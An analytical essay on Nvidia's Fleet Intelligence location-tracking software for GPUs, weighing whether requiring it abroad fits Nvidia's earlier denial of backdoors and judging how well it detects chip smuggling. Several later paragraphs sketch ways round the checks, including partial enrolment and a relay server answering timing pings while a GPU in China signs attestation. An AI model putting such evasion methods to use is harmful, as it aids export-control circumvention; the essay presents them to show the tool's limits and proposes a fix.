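There is a good case that Nvidia has been consistent. Reber's main claim was that Nvidia's GPUs contain no kill switches, backdoors or spyware, and Fleet Intelligence is none of these. Nvidia has announced it publicly, the customer installs it, and it only reads data. Reber condemned "hard-coded" controls, and an administrator can uninstall Fleet Intelligence. He never wrote that Nvidia would refuse to require software. He wrote that optional software is not a backdoor, which doesn't imply that compulsory software is one. Customers accept many conditions when they buy complicated equipment, and a neocloud that dislikes this requirement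 can, at least in theory, buy from AMD.

The first argument against Nvidia is that foreign neoclouds have lost the choice that was supposed to make its software acceptable. Reber had argued that phone features were acceptable, unlike kill switches, because they were optional, and four months later Nvidia put "Opt-In" in its headline about the software. TechPowerUp described the tool as largely opt-in until the November announcement. The software's purpose has also changed, because in 2025 it was meant to help customers, while a location report for a BIS audit mainly helps the US government, even if it also helps an honest customer get a licence.

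Consent is the hardest condition to judge. A neocloud that signs a contract requiring Fleet Intelligence has consented in the ordinary commercial sense. But by that standard, a buyer could also consent by contract to a published kill switch, which Reber plainly thinks would still be wrong. The case for consent would be even weaker if Nvidia applied the requirement to GPUs that customers bought when the tool was optional.

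The requirement doesn't contradict Nvidia's August 2025 denial or make it less likely to be true, but it departs from part of Reber's standard for good software. It doesn't give Nvidia a way to disable GPUs remotely, but customers who rent out their GPUs abroad must now install tracking software and be ready to show its records to an inspector.

That makes the post much less useful as an argument against the Chip Security Act. Nvidia now plans to require location checks in many countries using a tool it already has, which also fits Foster's account of what the company told him privately. Nvidia can still object to the law deciding who must use the checks, or to a stricter check than its own. Those objections are reasonable, but they have little to do with the post's arguments about hackers and the Clipper chip.

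Some readers will miss the distinction between software and hardware. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026), TechRadar's article on the announcement, had a page title that wrongly called the tool "hardware-level location tracking". The customer installs a program, and the chip itself doesn't change. A suspicious official in Beijing could make the same mistake as TechRadar.

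### What the software cannot show about a smuggled chip

A smuggler who buys servers through a shell company and ships them to China has no reason to install Fleet Intelligence. The dashboard lists only enrolled machines, so the smuggled ones would never appear. Nvidia would notice they were missing only if it compared the enrolled GPUs with a record of what the customer had bought, and it may not have a complete record when the chips have passed through a server manufacturer and several resellers.

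A dishonest neocloud could also enrol most of its GPUs and divert the rest. If it bought 1,000 and enrolled 900, the dashboard would show 900 healthy GPUs in the right country. An auditor who didn't know how many it had bought couldn't tell from the dashboard that 100 were missing.

The tool would be more helpful if someone moved a GPU after enrolling it. The machine would stop reporting, and investigators might learn from its last report when it disappeared and which customer had it. But machines also stop reporting for innocent reasons. NVIDIA, for example, advises customers that a firewall may be blocking the connection.

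Attestation checks a chip's identity and firmware, not its location, so a genuine Blackwell GPU passes in Shenzhen as well as in Singapore. A smuggler could leave a cheap server in Singapore and connect it to a Blackwell GPU in China. If the server answered the timed ping itself and forwarded only the request for signed measurements to the GPU, both the timing check and attestation could succeed. Requiring the GPU itself to sign the ping would prevent this.

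Fleet Intelligence doesn't solve the problem of remote use either. It would show that a rented GPU was busy, but the readings Nvidia lists don't include the renter's name. BIS wrote its new remote access rules to deal with this, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide.

Huang told the Senate that the tool would help "detect and prevent" smuggling. It can help detect smuggling if neoclouds have to enrol every GPU they buy and inspectors follow up on those that stop reporting. It can prevent smuggling only by deterring smugglers, since it can't disable a chip. Nvidia has promised to keep inspecting sites, but it hasn't said whether it will check the enrolled GPUs against its sales records.
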